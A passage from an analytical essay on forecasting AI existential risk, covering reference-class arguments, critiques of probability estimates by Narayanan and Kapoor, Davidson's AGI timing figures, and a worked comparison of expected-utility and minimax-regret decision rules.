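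The existing classes have some value, and calling them worthless goes too far. The species class is a reason to take the danger seriously, while the many feared inventions that did not end humanity are a reason not to assume the worst. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is more than a speculative fantasy and that most of his classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%. His evidence is about good enough for these modest conclusions, but not for telling a government whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%.

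*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities, but they give no numbers. One of their readers similarly argued that if uncertainty is so great, they can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy that works well when the risk is negligible should also work well when it is high.

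The reply also accidentally shows why numbers are useful. Its example is a hypothetical sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-assisted cyberattack that the sceptic considers 1% likely. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the sceptic had only gone from "negligible" to "unlikely".

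Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised what may be the most practical difficulty, which is that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and it can't learn that from a single probability. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and engineers were certain to deflect it, the probability of disaster would be about zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Forecasts of AI risk likewise depend on the precautions that forecasters expect. Three of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates because governments were responding. If a government relaxed because of those lower estimates, they would then be too low.

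Some arguments for caution try to avoid relying on an estimate of the conditional risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* proposes that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Whether AGI meets this test depends heavily on its timing. Before counting any evidence about AI, Davidson's formula gives a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years of the start of 2027 with his best-guess first-trial probability of 1/300, and 0.9% with 1/1000, the cautious end of his range. For anyone who thinks humanity might not survive AGI, the first figure meets the threshold and the second nearly does. But the test doesn't determine which precautions to take or how much they should cost.

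### Two rules for the same decision

Joe Halpern, who objected to Davidson's use of a single average probability, thought the main gap in the report was that it didn't connect its estimates to decisions. In his answer, Davidson worked through a small invented example. Somebody has to decide whether to invest in AI safety research, and the value of each choice depends on when AGI arrives:

| Choice | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
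|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

There are five probability models with equal weight. One implies that AGI is near and four that it is far away.

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Investing has an expected utility of 3 × 1/5, or 0.6. Not investing always yields 1, so it is the better choice under this rule.

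Halpern prefers a rule that minimises the worst possible regret, where regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. If AGI is far away, someone who invested gets 0 instead of 1, a regret of 1. If AGI is near, someone who didn't invest gets 1 instead of 3, a regret of 2. Investing is therefore the better choice under this rule, because its worst regret is smaller.

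Halpern's full version multiplies each regret by the weight of the model behind it, with the most trusted models at a weight of 1. Evidence that changes the weights can therefore change the decision. If the model in which AGI is near had less than half the weight of each of the others, its regret of 2 would be less than 1 after weighting, and the decision under the rule would be not to invest.

The two rules disagree less often than the example suggests. Under expected utility, investing is better once the probability that AGI is near exceeds one third. If the probability stays at one fifth, the rules disagree only when investing if AGI is near is worth between 2 and 5. Neither rule recommends investing if that value is below 2, and both do if it is above 5. Someone who thinks safety research could prevent human extinction would presumably set the value far above 5.

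If extinction is bad enough, maximising expected utility justifies almost any precaution against it, however unlikely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they give up in this life. The comparison is fair when someone uses a one-in-a-million risk to justify stopping AI research, but much less so for a decision like Davidson's, where the chance that AGI is near is one in five and the cost is a research budget.
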